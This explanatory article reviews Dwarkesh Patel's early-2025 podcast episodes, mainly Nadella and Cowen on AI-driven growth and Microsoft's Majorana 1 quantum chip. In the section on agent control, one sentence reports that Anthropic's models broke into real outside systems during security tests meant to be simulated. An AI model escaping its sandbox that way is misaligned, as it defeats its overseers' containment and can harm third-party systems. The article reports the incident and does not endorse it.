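# The Dwarkesh Podcast, January to March 2025: Satya Nadella, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer

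## The podcast and its nine episodes of early 2025

The *Dwarkesh Podcast* is a series of long interviews with scientists, historians, economists and technology executives. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, began it in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He released nine episodes between 9 January and 25 March 2025, when he was 24. In three of them, the guests said how far and how fast they expected AI to change the world. These guests were the economist Tyler Cowen, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and, in a joint interview, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who help lead work on Google's Gemini models. The other six episodes dealt mostly with war, China and human evolution.

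Most of the interviews last between one hour and two and a quarter hours, and Patel publishes transcripts. Preparing for them takes far longer. In *AMA*, the question session that closed the quarter, Patel said he picks guests by asking himself whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything they have written and talking to people about their research. He turns down influential people more often than not. He told the finance company Mercury, for a profile, that to prepare for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he would read most of the lab's papers from the previous couple of years and consult a dozen AI researchers. Before he met Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, he programmed a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

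Guests could therefore go into technical detail, which probably explains much of the show's standing in the industry. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) called it "vital listening" for people working on the technology, and The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel* described Patel as Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster.

### AI at the turn of 2025

Much of the argument in the AI episodes is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. There is no agreed test for it. In *Human evolution and AI evolution*, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2024) suggested defining it as a system that does nearly any task as well as 99% of people, and Patel accepted that. But *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, Arena Magazine's review of Patel's book, highlights a footnote warning that every interviewee uses a different definition.

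Scaling means improving AI models by making them larger and using more data and computing power. Inference-time compute is the computing power a trained model uses while answering. A hyperscaler is a company, such as Microsoft or Google, that runs data centers around the world and rents out computing power. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its makers and users intend.

Reasoning models were new at the time. These language models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses a lot of inference-time compute. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and showed a stronger successor, o3, in December. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and programming at a much lower price. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier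 research and experiments. Investors wondered whether anyone still needed so many chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The big American companies kept building data centers anyway. Microsoft had said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year.

### The nine releases

Patel lists release dates and running times but no recording dates, and he released some conversations months after recording them. According to the episode notes, he interviewed Cowen at the Progress Conference 2024, which was held in October. Dean and Shazeer refer to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held each December, as "last week", so they probably spoke in December 2024. Cowen therefore spoke before OpenAI had shown o3, and Dean and Shazeer probably spoke before R1 came out.

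| Release (2025) | Guest and subject | Length | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Tyler Cowen on AI and economic growth | 1:00 | October 2024, Progress Conference |
| 16 January | Sarah Paine on the war for India | 2:13 | Unknown |
| 23 January | Sarah Paine on Japan's defeat | 2:08 | Unknown |
| 30 January | Sarah Paine on Mao's victory in China | 1:48 | Unknown |
| 12 February | Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on Google and AGI | 2:15 | Probably December 2024 |
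| 19 February | Satya Nadella on AGI, growth and a quantum chip | 1:16 | Unknown |
| 5 March | "Notes on China", Patel alone | 0:20 | Unknown |
| 12 March | Joseph Henrich on cultural evolution | 1:53 | Unknown |
| 25 March | Question session with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken | 0:50 | Shortly before release |

Paine's lectures take up about six of the nearly fourteen hours, and the three AI interviews take up about four and a half. Patel joked in March that, by minutes watched, he hosts the Sarah Paine podcast and occasionally talks about AI.

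### War, culture and kinship

Paine is a historian at the US Naval War College. She gave her three lectures before an audience, and Patel interviewed her after each. The first, *Sarah Paine — The war for India*, explains why the United States got so little from courting both India and Pakistan during the Cold War. Paine argues that countries cooperate when they share a primary enemy, especially one that threatens each country's existence. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted incompatible things after the Second World War, but they all had to get rid of Hitler first. Germany, Italy and Japan were closer in ideology but had different main enemies, so they fought parallel wars and lost them one by one.

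In South Asia the rule worked against the United States. China conquered Tibet in 1950 and built roads across it. The best road crossed the Aksai Chin plateau, which India claimed. In 1962, while the Soviet Union was occupied with the Cuban missile crisis, China attacked and took the plateau. India, which had spent years pleading China's case abroad, doubled its army and looked to the Soviet Union as a counterweight, while Pakistan saw China as a partner against India. Each of those pairs shared an enemy. America's main enemy was the Soviet Union, but it wasn't the main enemy of either India or Pakistan, so American weapons for one country simply alarmed the other.

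Aid earned little gratitude either. During the Bihar famine of 1967, the United States sent India a fifth of its own wheat crop, but President Johnson, furious about India's sympathy for North Vietnam, released each shipment only at the last minute. Indira Gandhi resolved that India would never again beg for food.

Patel asked whether the United States should have picked India or Pakistan. Paine replied that Pakistan had the right location for spy planes and listening posts until satellites replaced them, and that a shared worry about China now draws India and the United States together. Patel also objected that primary enemies seem permanent in the lecture, yet China and the Soviet Union fell out even though both were Leninist states. Paine pointed to territory Russia had taken from China and to Stalin's willingness to let the Chinese do the dying in Korea. That explains the split, but it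 suggests the theory is better at explaining alliances afterwards than at predicting them. Paine advises guessing who fears whom, then reassessing early and often.

In the second lecture, Paine traces Japan's defeat to its ideas and its economy. She treats bushido, the samurai code that emphasized honor and death, as bad strategy. In his outline, Patel also lists crippled logistics, poor communication between the army and navy, and the Kwantung Army, which seized Manchuria in 1931 without orders from Tokyo. He attributes the war with the United States to the oil shortage that followed the American embargo.

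The third lecture describes Mao as a military genius and a disaster in peacetime. He won a civil war in which his forces were outnumbered five to one, then held power for decades without facing an insurgency. The Communists had recruited peasants by promising them land, but Mao later took the land back and put it into collectives. He had peasants make iron in their backyards and kill birds, and China suffered the first nationwide famine in its history.

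Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, works on a much longer timescale. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel began by asking how one group of perhaps a few thousand people displaced nearly all of the several human species that lived across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago. Neanderthals had larger brains, and ancient DNA shows no obvious genetic change that would explain why this group won. Henrich does not know what advantage it had, but he suspects a package of tools and social customs that kept many people in contact, because a large connected population, which he calls a collective brain, can maintain technology that a small one loses. The Dorset people of the Arctic probably had better technology at first, but they spread out, their languages diverged, they lost skills, and the Inuit wiped them out.

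His best example of how such knowledge accumulates is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, but the poison still builds up in the body over the years. Peoples in South America developed a long procedure that removes the poison, without needing to know why it worked. Households that process their cassava more thoroughly have more surviving children, and other people copy the recipes of healthy and successful families, so the better recipe spreads. When the plant reached Africa without the recipe, people ate it badly processed and developed goitre.

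Patel doubted that anyone would notice a smaller benefit, such as spices killing microbes. Henrich answered that culture, like natural selection, can pick up tiny advantages, but may need a thousand years. Patel then wondered how people who follow custom so strictly ever innovate. Henrich replied that once a method is good, nearly every change makes it worse, and that copying errors supply more novelty than people think.

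Such a process is hard to start because a brain that is good at learning from others is of little use while the others know nothing worth learning. Henrich thinks our ancestors got past this because they had hands that could use tools, lived in large groups for protection against predators, and faced a climate that changed too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful.

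Henrich also argues that the Catholic Church unintentionally set off the Industrial Revolution. The medieval Church banned marriage between cousins and other relatives, which gradually broke up Europe's clans. People without a clan had to deal with strangers in towns, guilds and universities, and ideas spread further. The theory is attractive but much harder to test than the one about cassava, where the illness appeared as soon as the recipe was missing. The proposed chain of causes spans centuries in which much else changed in Europe.

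He and Patel spent about ten minutes on whether AGI would be superhuman at cultural learning. Patel had raised a related argument with Greenberg in December, crediting it to the researcher Quintin Pope. Human groups kept losing what they knew, so once they could retain it, they advanced suddenly. Developers can already train each new model on the old model's data, so AI has less room for a similar leap.

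### China, careers and *The Scaling Era*

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on China* is a short essay on a two-week trip to Beijing, Shanghai and four other cities, and Patel says he does not really understand the country. His main observation, about construction, is that America subsidizes demand and restricts supply, while China does the reverse. He writes that Americans protect every Victorian house and cannot replace a fallen bridge, while Chinese officials will flatten a 500-year-old temple to build towers that nobody wants to live in. The essay also covers young people, public opinion, censorship and technology.

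In the March session, Patel talked with two friends, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at the AI company Anthropic, to mark the digital release of *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019-2025*. The book, which Patel wrote with Gavin Leech, sorts excerpts from his interviews by topic and adds definitions in the margins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why scaling works, and a page later Hassabis sets out DeepMind's plans. Cowen argues that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth.

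A listener asked what a 17-year-old should study, given AGI. Patel first suggested becoming a podcaster, then admitted that he distrusts career advice in general. Douglas predicted that AI would multiply what one person can do each year, so a programmer with an AI assistant would soon be managing a small team of AIs, and later something like a company. He thought deep technical knowledge would still matter in four years because somebody would have to direct the AIs. Bricken, who had stopped paying into his retirement account, advised learning with AI tools from the start and was wary of subjects built on memorizing facts.

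Patel defended the idea that people would remain useful. He said models still lacked the long-term coherence that building a company takes, and that even getting an office is complicated. He was also puzzled that language models with so much knowledge in memory had not, as far as he knew in March 2025, connected facts across fields, as Don Swanson did when he linked magnesium deficiency to migraine. Douglas thought that predicting internet text does not teach research, and that models would need reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks closer to research.

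### Interviews as evidence

An interview is good evidence of what people are willing to say in public, and sometimes of what they believe. Patel told Greenberg that his talks with the heads of AI companies had mainly taught him how much conviction each of them has in scaling. Sutskever and Amodei seemed to think that larger versions of existing systems would reach AGI before long. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, as Patel understood him, expected a useful technology that would improve over time. These differences matter because they steer investment, but they are weak evidence about whether scaling will lead to AGI, since the people who believe in it most are also using it to raise money. In March, Patel described the work of a successful lab chief as raising money, building up hype and setting out a vision.

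TIME noted that some critics find podcasts like Patel's too friendly to technology leaders, who get room for meandering answers. Patel does challenge his guests, Paine and Henrich as much as anyone, but no host can audit a company's internal figures during a conversation.

Access and money also tie the show to the industry. Microsoft announced its Majorana 1 quantum chip on the day the Nadella episode came out, so Patel must have heard about it before the public did. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, sponsored the Google, Nadella, Henrich and Paine interviews, according to Patel's episode notes. Nothing suggests that a sponsor influenced any questions, but Patel has his own stake in the industry, having put the advertising money from his Zuckerberg interview into Nvidia as soon as it arrived.

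## Satya Nadella and Tyler Cowen on AI, economic growth and compute spending

In Patel's *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Nadella dismissed any AI company's own claim to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test instead. He reasoned that if AI is another Industrial Revolution, growth should speed up to match. He expected most of the gains to go to the industries that use AI, and companies like Microsoft to do well by supplying them.

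He was imprecise about the number. In the same answer he mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. He also supposed that rich countries grow at 2% and that inflation cancels this growth, but 2% is roughly their real GDP growth, the yearly rise in output after removing inflation. The choice of figure matters because growth compounds. An economy growing at a rate *g* for 30 years ends up (1 + *g*)³⁰ times its original size.

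| Real growth per year | Time to double | Size after 30 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.8 times | Roughly the rich countries' usual rate |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 2.1 times | That rate plus Cowen's half point for AI |
| 5% | 14 years | 4.3 times | Nadella, for rich countries |
| 7% | 10 years | 7.6 times | Nadella, in passing |
| 10% | 7 years | 17 times | Nadella, for the world |

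Even at 10%, the hundredfold larger world economy that Noam Shazeer forecast on the podcast a week earlier would take 48 years.

### Whether people run out of work

Near the end, Patel asked whether anything will ever automate all cognitive labor, meaning whatever a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected that cognitive labor isn't a fixed set of tasks. An AI agent can sort his email, leaving him to review the three drafts that matter. AI may learn to do that too, he said, but then "there will be a third thing".

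Patel compared workers to horses, which still beat cars on some terrain, though nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella answered that people have valued cognitive labor in its present narrow sense for only about 200 years, and he asked why they couldn't keep their agency in a world with powerful cognitive machines. This doesn't really answer the objection. Earlier tools left new work for people because the tools couldn't do it. A machine that learns new tasks as easily as old ones would take the new work too, so Nadella's historical argument holds only while AI is worse than people at the newest work.

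Nadella rejects AGI as a yardstick, but his own benchmark of tens of trillions of dollars in new value probably requires something close to it. Patel pointed out that this is on the scale of all human wages, which he put at around $60 trillion. To produce that much, AI would have to replace or multiply a large part of human labor.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

Patel opened the January episode by asking Cowen why AI won't push growth above 20%. Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point. His first reason is cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive, or the musicians will leave. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured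 goods. As sectors with slow productivity growth take a larger share of spending, overall growth slows towards theirs.

Cowen guesses that government makes up about 18% of the American economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. He adds nonprofits and gets to half. Using AI badly won't make these organizations disappear, and he thinks replacing them would take about 30 years. His categories overlap, since public schools are part of government and many hospitals are nonprofits, so their combined share is probably somewhat less than half.

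Slow sectors alone can't hold growth down to Cowen's figure of 2.5%. If half the economy grows at 2% and the other half at 10%, the total at first grows at 6%. For the total to grow at 2.5%, the fast half has to grow at only 3%. Cowen's figure therefore requires either that other obstacles slow the fast half or that its share of the economy shrinks quickly as its prices fall.

Cowen sees several bottlenecks to growth from AI. AI needs a great deal of energy, and new nuclear plants may take ten years or more. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, written a few weeks after the episode came out, Cowen (2025) argues that if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval becomes the limit. He also borrows the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of a whole team. Once AIs are good enough, the worst performers will be the humans. Cowen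 also expects people to resist AI. He told the conference audience that they were the bottleneck, and that those who were terrified of AI would become bigger ones. He expects many others to see the benefits and still not want to raise their children for a different world.

He calls the half point "very much a guess". He told Patel that it would transform the world over 30 or 40 years. That seems overstated, because after 30 years an economy growing at 2.5% is only 16% larger than one growing at 2%. The world could still be transformed if GDP misses much of what AI does for people, such as extending their lives.

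### Billions of extra workers

Patel first objected that the cost disease argument depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a general rule that when one input becomes abundant, the others become the constraint. For example, much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce.

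Patel then asked about adding a billion or ten billion brilliant, conscientious workers. The economist Chad Jones, who had spoken at the same conference, has a model in which population is the main input to growth, so a huge increase in population makes growth explode. Cowen doesn't accept the model. He wasn't sure that even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, and he cited Renaissance Florence, which had about 60,000 people and produced an astonishing amount of great art. Yet he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's people couldn't sustain today's economy. He thinks shrinking an organization can destroy it, but growing it doesn't bring proportional gains. He may be right, but his only support was a comparison to companies and nonprofits that implode when they shrink.

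Patel's best historical case was China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades. Cowen said it had started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, while the richest ones have to invent theirs. Cowen put typical growth during the Industrial Revolution at about 1.5%. China's growth shows that roads, power stations and bureaucracies can expand at 10% a year for a long time, but not that new ideas can do the same.

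The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long critique of the episode. He could make sense of the conversation only by assuming that AI progress stalls well short of superintelligence. He accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He thought energy could plausibly limit growth, but only after the economy had grown a lot. He also argued that Cowen's own expectations, taken one at a time, imply that AI would add more than half a percentage point to annual growth.

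In his February essay, Cowen says he isn't pessimistic about AI models and that his optimism matches the average of what people in the field tell him. That rules out Mowshowitz's reading but doesn't answer the fallacy charge. There, the two men disagree about how much extra intelligence is worth while everything around it stays the same, which nobody has measured. Cowen points to the modest link between IQ and wages. That link comes from comparing people with one another, so it's a weak guide to the effect of adding billions of workers who are smarter than any of them.

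Cowen's view has barely changed since, and he repeated the half-point estimate in January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). In Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, the interviewer objected that autonomous agents will remove the human bottleneck from areas such as call centers. Cowen agreed that call centers will be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but they are a small part of most economies, and he expects progress to spread slowly from sector to sector.

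### $80 billion or $800 billion

Microsoft's budget looks small if Nadella believes in 10% growth. Patel calculated on air that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would mean $10 trillion of new output every year, and asked why Microsoft would spend $80 billion on data centers and not $800 billion. His $10 trillion figure is a little high for AI's contribution, since the world economy already grows at about 3% without much help from AI, but the same question would apply at $7 trillion.

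Nadella said supply and demand have to match eventually. He watches what customers pay to use AI models because it shows whether past capital spending has turned into current demand. Patel pointed out that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, before there was a product. He added that Victorian investors hadn't waited for ticket sales before building railways, and Nadella replied that there was "a lot of money lost."

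Rough arithmetic supports Nadella. If the equipment lasts about five years, replacing $800 billion of it costs $160 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff, and Microsoft's AI revenue was then running at $13 billion a year. Even if AI creates trillions of dollars of value, Microsoft can cover its costs only with the share it receives as revenue.

Patel had projected that the $13 billion would grow tenfold in about four years, which requires growth of 78% a year. Microsoft had reported 175% growth for the previous year, which would have multiplied revenue 57-fold over four years, so he was already allowing for a sharp slowdown.

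Nadella also predicted overbuilding. He said companies and governments had all heard that they needed more energy and computing power, and would race to build it. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because he expected prices to fall.

### Many winners and cheaper intelligence

This strategy works best if no single model maker takes the whole market, and Nadella doubts that any will. Investors once told him Amazon had already won cloud computing, but corporate customers insist on several suppliers. He expects open-source models to limit what closed ones can charge, and governments to step in if AI becomes as powerful as people say. He is less sure about consumer products, and cited ChatGPT as one that had already pulled away.

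Patel suggested that a lab with AGI could use it to build better AI and entrench its lead. Nadella answered that models need storage and ordinary computing as well as AI chips, so they will still depend on the hyperscalers. That dependence protects Microsoft's business, but it doesn't stop one model from beating the rest. Patel returned to the subject in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, where he imagined a model that learns on the job in every workplace and pools what it learns. Nadella conceded that if only one model were deployed that widely, it would win, but he didn't expect that to happen. The market for AI coding tools supported his view, though Microsoft was the company losing its dominance. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who also interviewed Nadella that day, estimated that the market had grown about tenfold in a year while Microsoft's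 share had dropped from nearly all of it to under a quarter.

Nadella also believes that cheaper AI raises total spending on AI. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft sold few servers in India, for example, but a great deal of cloud computing once customers could rent it in small amounts. Patel said intelligence already cost him next to nothing and he would pay a hundred times more for a smarter model. Nadella thought models had to become both smarter and cheaper. Demand has soared since, but models also got smarter over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from lower prices.

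### Liability, wages and sandboxes

Nadella named three things that would hold AI back however capable it became, the biggest being law. Property, rights and liability all belong to people, so nobody can deploy a powerful AI unless some human is legally responsible for what it does. He said runaway AI may be a real problem, but he expected legal problems to come first, since no society will accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. Patel asked about countries with more accommodating laws. Nadella trusted the world to deal with rogue states as it does now, though that would be hard if the rogue state were also the one growing at 10%.

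The next limit is political. Labor receives around 60% of income, and Nadella doesn't think a democracy can remain stable if capital earns a return and labor doesn't. He expects societies to value other kinds of work, such as physical therapy, more highly. He admitted this might be naive and didn't explain what would raise those wages.

The last is control. Nadella said Microsoft sets aside computing power for alignment and would monitor agents as it monitors software for cyberattacks. Patel asked what assurance he would want before letting an agent that can do weeks of work operate in a large company. Nadella wanted a guarantee that it stays inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with restricted permissions. Patel noted that AI already searches the web, and Nadella replied that developers can still control where the code it writes runs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models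 had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations, so even a leading lab could not yet give that guarantee.

### How fast organizations change

Nadella's view of adoption is closer to Cowen's than his benchmark suggests. He recalled that before spreadsheets and email, a multinational company prepared its forecasts by fax and interoffice memo, and that the improvement came only when people changed the process. In November 2025 he added that growth from the Industrial Revolution took 70 years to appear. His hopes were no more modest than before, though, and he said he would love to see its 200 years of change compressed into 20, "if we're lucky". At Cowen's 1.5% a year, output grows about 20-fold in 200 years, and matching that in 20 years would take growth of 16% a year.

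Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they too use clinical trials as an example. But they treat bottlenecks as the place to start work, asking what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could be redesigned. If they're right, Cowen's half-point growth estimate is partly a forecast about politics, and better institutions could raise it.

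By the time of his second interview, Nadella also had less to fear from an AGI announcement. Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under terms agreed in October 2025, an independent panel had to verify any such claim, and Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032 either way. An amendment in April 2026 fixed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030 regardless of technological progress. It also ended the exclusivity that Nadella had stressed to Patel, under which only Microsoft could sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.

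### Computing power became scarce

Dylan Patel pressed Nadella about Microsoft's pause in data center construction. In the second half of 2024, the company had given up sites, some of which competitors took, and SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella said he hadn't wanted to serve mainly one customer or fill his data centers with a single generation of chips. But he admitted to capacity constraints, which had led Microsoft to rent from smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda more than a year earlier than planned.

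The shortage had not ended by October 2026. In the quarter to September 2026, Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts rose 73% to $677 billion. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), reported that demand still exceeded supply, that some rented capacity was arriving late and that prices for the best models were higher than Microsoft had expected. Cheap leases may still appear in 2027 or 2028, but there was no sign of them in October 2026.

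Azure includes ordinary computing, so these figures can't confirm Patel's revenue projection, but they do show how bold it was. The $130 billion he imagined for AI alone by early 2029 is about equal to Azure's entire annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026.

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion that quarter. According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), the company expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter and about $170 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about a fifth of the $800 billion that Patel proposed and roughly double the $80 billion budget he had found too small, though that budget covered only AI data centers.

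### What growth figures can show

None of this has brought growth close to 10%. The world economy grew a little over 3% in 2025 and the American economy about 2%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4 or 5% more reasonable. That could count as success by the looser figure Nadella gave for rich countries.

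Nadella set no date, so slow growth in 2026 doesn't refute him. Cowen's forecast is hard to test because the increase he predicts is small compared with the normal variation in growth. If annual growth typically strays 1.5 percentage points from its average, it takes about 36 years of data to distinguish an extra half point from chance.

Data center construction also makes AI's effect on growth harder to judge. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is more than double Cowen's half point, but it comes from building data centers and will fade once spending on them stops rising. Nadella and Cowen were discussing the effects of AI after it is built. *Artificial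 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds only a small effect on productivity so far and attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

Growth of 10% would be obvious within a few years. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on even faster growth, over whether American output per person will rise at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against.

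## Microsoft's Majorana 1 quantum chip

Microsoft announced its Majorana 1 chip on 19 February 2025, the day Nadella's episode came out, and he had one in front of him during the interview. He told Patel that Microsoft finally had "existence proof" of Majorana zero modes, states of electrons that physicists had been trying to detect for well over a decade. He expected the design to hold a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and to yield thousands of error-corrected ones. Asked when, he said "maybe '27, '28, '29". He thought nobody would build a quantum computer big enough to be useful without something like it.

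Nadella also hoped developers could train AI models on simulations run on quantum computers. These machines suit problems with little data but an enormous number of possible states, such as simulating how molecules behave. Microsoft was already training models on simulations from conventional supercomputers, and he wanted quantum computers to take over part of the work.

Microsoft published a second paper in *Nature* that day, on Muse, an AI model trained on recordings of video games. Muse takes a player's controller input and generates the game's response. Nadella planned a catalog of games made this way, and thought gaming data might be as valuable to Microsoft as YouTube is to Google.

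### How a Majorana qubit would work

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Heat, radiation or a flaw in the material easily disturbs a superposition, and errors accumulate over a long calculation. Engineers usually deal with this by spreading the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checking them for errors. Nadella's figures imply a few hundred physical qubits for each logical one, so even the machine he describes would need error correction.

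A topological qubit should have fewer errors in the first place. Microsoft lays an aluminum wire about 60 nanometers wide on a semiconductor and cools it to near absolute zero. The aluminum then becomes a superconductor, in which electrons pair up and flow without resistance. An unpaired electron normally needs extra energy to exist in the superconductor, and the minimum is called the gap. Theory predicts that at the right voltage and magnetic field, the wire enters a topological phase, in which an unpaired electron needs no extra energy and is shared between the wire's two ends. The state at each end is called a Majorana zero mode.

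The wire stores information in its parity, which is whether it contains an even or an odd number of electrons. A disturbance at one end can't reveal or change the parity, because the information is shared between both ends. This also makes the parity hard to measure. Microsoft (2025), in *Microsoft unveils Majorana 1*, compares the task to distinguishing a billion electrons from a billion and one. To read the parity, its engineers connect both ends of the wire to a quantum dot, a tiny device that stores charge. The parity slightly alters how much charge the dot can hold, which changes how the dot reflects microwaves.

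A full qubit, which Microsoft calls a tetron, has two such wires joined in the shape of an H, with a zero mode at each of the four tips. A working qubit needs both Z and X measurements. A Z measurement reads the parity of one wire. An X measurement reads the parity shared by neighboring tips of the two wires and puts the qubit into a superposition of the Z states.

### The paper, the press release and the roadmap

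The *Nature* paper reported much less than Nadella claimed. Microsoft's team measured the parity of single wires in two devices, with an error probability of about 1%, and found that the parity flipped about once per millisecond. The paper stated that these measurements could not by themselves show whether the states were topological. Readers of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog soon found a note from *Nature*'s editors in the review file. The editors wrote that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" in Microsoft's devices, and that they had published the work because its device design "might enable fusion experiments using future Majorana zero modes".

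The claim of a topological qubit came from the press announcement, which also said Microsoft had placed eight on a chip. Chetan Nayak, who leads the company's quantum hardware work, said in a comment on the blog that the team had submitted the paper in March 2024 and built a tetron later. He had shown the new data to more than 100 researchers that week. Aaronson, in *FAQ on Microsoft’s topological qubit thing* (2025), hoped Microsoft would succeed but concluded that *Nature*'s reviewers had not ruled on the qubit claim.

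The million qubits are a goal on Microsoft's roadmap. The company planned to entangle two tetrons next, then use all eight to detect errors in two logical qubits, and later build larger arrays. Patel didn't ask what the paper proved, but he did point out that Google and IBM had announced about 100 physical qubits, compared with Microsoft's one. Nadella replied that Microsoft also wrote software for other companies' quantum computers and had reached 24 logical qubits that way.

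### Earlier claims

Physicists had reason to be wary. A team under Leo Kouwenhoven at Delft reported signs of Majorana states in 2012, and Microsoft set up a laboratory there in 2016 with him as director, according to Physics World. At a Microsoft conference in September 2017, Kouwenhoven handed a "Majorana chip" to Nadella, who said "this seems like a transistor moment to me". Nadella made the same comparison to Patel more than seven years later. *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (Ivezic, 2026) traces the 2017 remark to Microsoft's transcript.

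In 2018 Kouwenhoven's team published much stronger evidence for Majorana states in *Nature*. The physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, who had worked on the 2012 study, obtained the data and found problems. The journal issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern* in 2020 and retracted the paper in 2021. The team had made undisclosed corrections to the data, and recalibration moved the key values by 8%. In *Perspective on Majorana bound-states in hybrid superconductor-semiconductor nanowires* (2024), Kouwenhoven acknowledged that signals once taken for Majorana states were false positives.

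Retraction Watch's *Science Majorana paper earns an expression of concern* reported that a 2020 paper in *Science*, by a Copenhagen group that included Microsoft employees, also received an expression of concern. *Science* eventually corrected that paper but did not retract it, according to Scientific American. *Nature* published a formal critique of the February 2025 paper in June 2026 and had not retracted the paper at that time.

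### The gap protocol and the March 2025 meeting

Disorder in the material can produce ordinary states that look like Majorana zero modes. To screen for these, Microsoft uses the topological gap protocol, an automated test that engineers run before measuring parity. The test checks for a peak in conductance at zero voltage at both ends of a wire. It also measures how well current crosses between the ends, because very little should get through below the gap. Theory predicts that the gap should close and then reopen as the magnetic field rises and the wire enters the topological phase, so the test checks for this too. The protocol uses a coarse scan to find promising combinations of voltage and field, then a finer scan to determine whether each one passes.

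Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, criticized the protocol at the American Physical Society's meeting in Anaheim in March 2025. He argued that it could give different answers for the same device depending on the range of fields and voltages included, and that it would label ordinary regions as topological. He said anyone who claimed to have a topological qubit was selling "a dangerous fairy tale". Roman Lutchyn of Microsoft stood up to object. According to Rini's *Microsoft's Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions* (2025), Lutchyn conceded that false positives occur but said they were very unlikely.

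Microsoft gave its reasons in April 2025 in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*. The team argued that changing the settings may move the edges of a region but seldom causes the protocol to classify an ordinary region as topological. The team put the chance that a passing region is ordinary at below 8%. In a rerun of the most disordered simulations of one design, 45 regions passed, and all of them were topological. If 7.9% of such passes were false, the chance of 45 correct ones in a row would be 0.921⁴⁵, or about 2.5%, so 7.9% is a cautious upper limit. But the calculation assumes that the simulations behave like the real devices, which is largely what the critics doubt.

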